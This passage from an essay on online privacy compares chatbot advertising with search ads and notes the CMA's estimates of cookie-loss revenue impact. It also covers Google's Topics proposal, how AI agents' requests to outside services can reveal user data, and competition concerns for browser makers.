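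These limits don't affect what people tell a chatbot directly, and a company that receives such information has little need for cookies. Google's search engine, for example, chooses ads largely from what people type, and uses third-party cookies mainly to find out whether they bought something afterwards. The CMA reported that losing these cookies would cost Google's search business at most 10% of its ad revenue, against 10% to 20% for YouTube. A chatbot with ads is in much the same position as a search engine. Stricter limits on trackers might even bring it more advertising money, since it would still know what its users want when other sites could no longer track them.

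A browser also couldn't protect a chat the way Topics was meant to protect browsing. Topics could replace a list of websites with the word "running" because an ad company can sell shoes without the list, but a chatbot needs the actual question to give a useful answer.

The studies of Topics are more relevant to agents' requests to outside services. Duan and colleagues found that these requests also reveal more when a company can link them. Starting each task with fresh cookies and no login would make the requests harder to link, but it wouldn't hide a home address that appears in every map request.

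Browser makers may also face the competition problem again if they limit what rival companies' agents can do. One way to deal with this, modeled on the promises the CMA obtained from Google, is to let the browser maker set the limits as long as its own products must obey them too.
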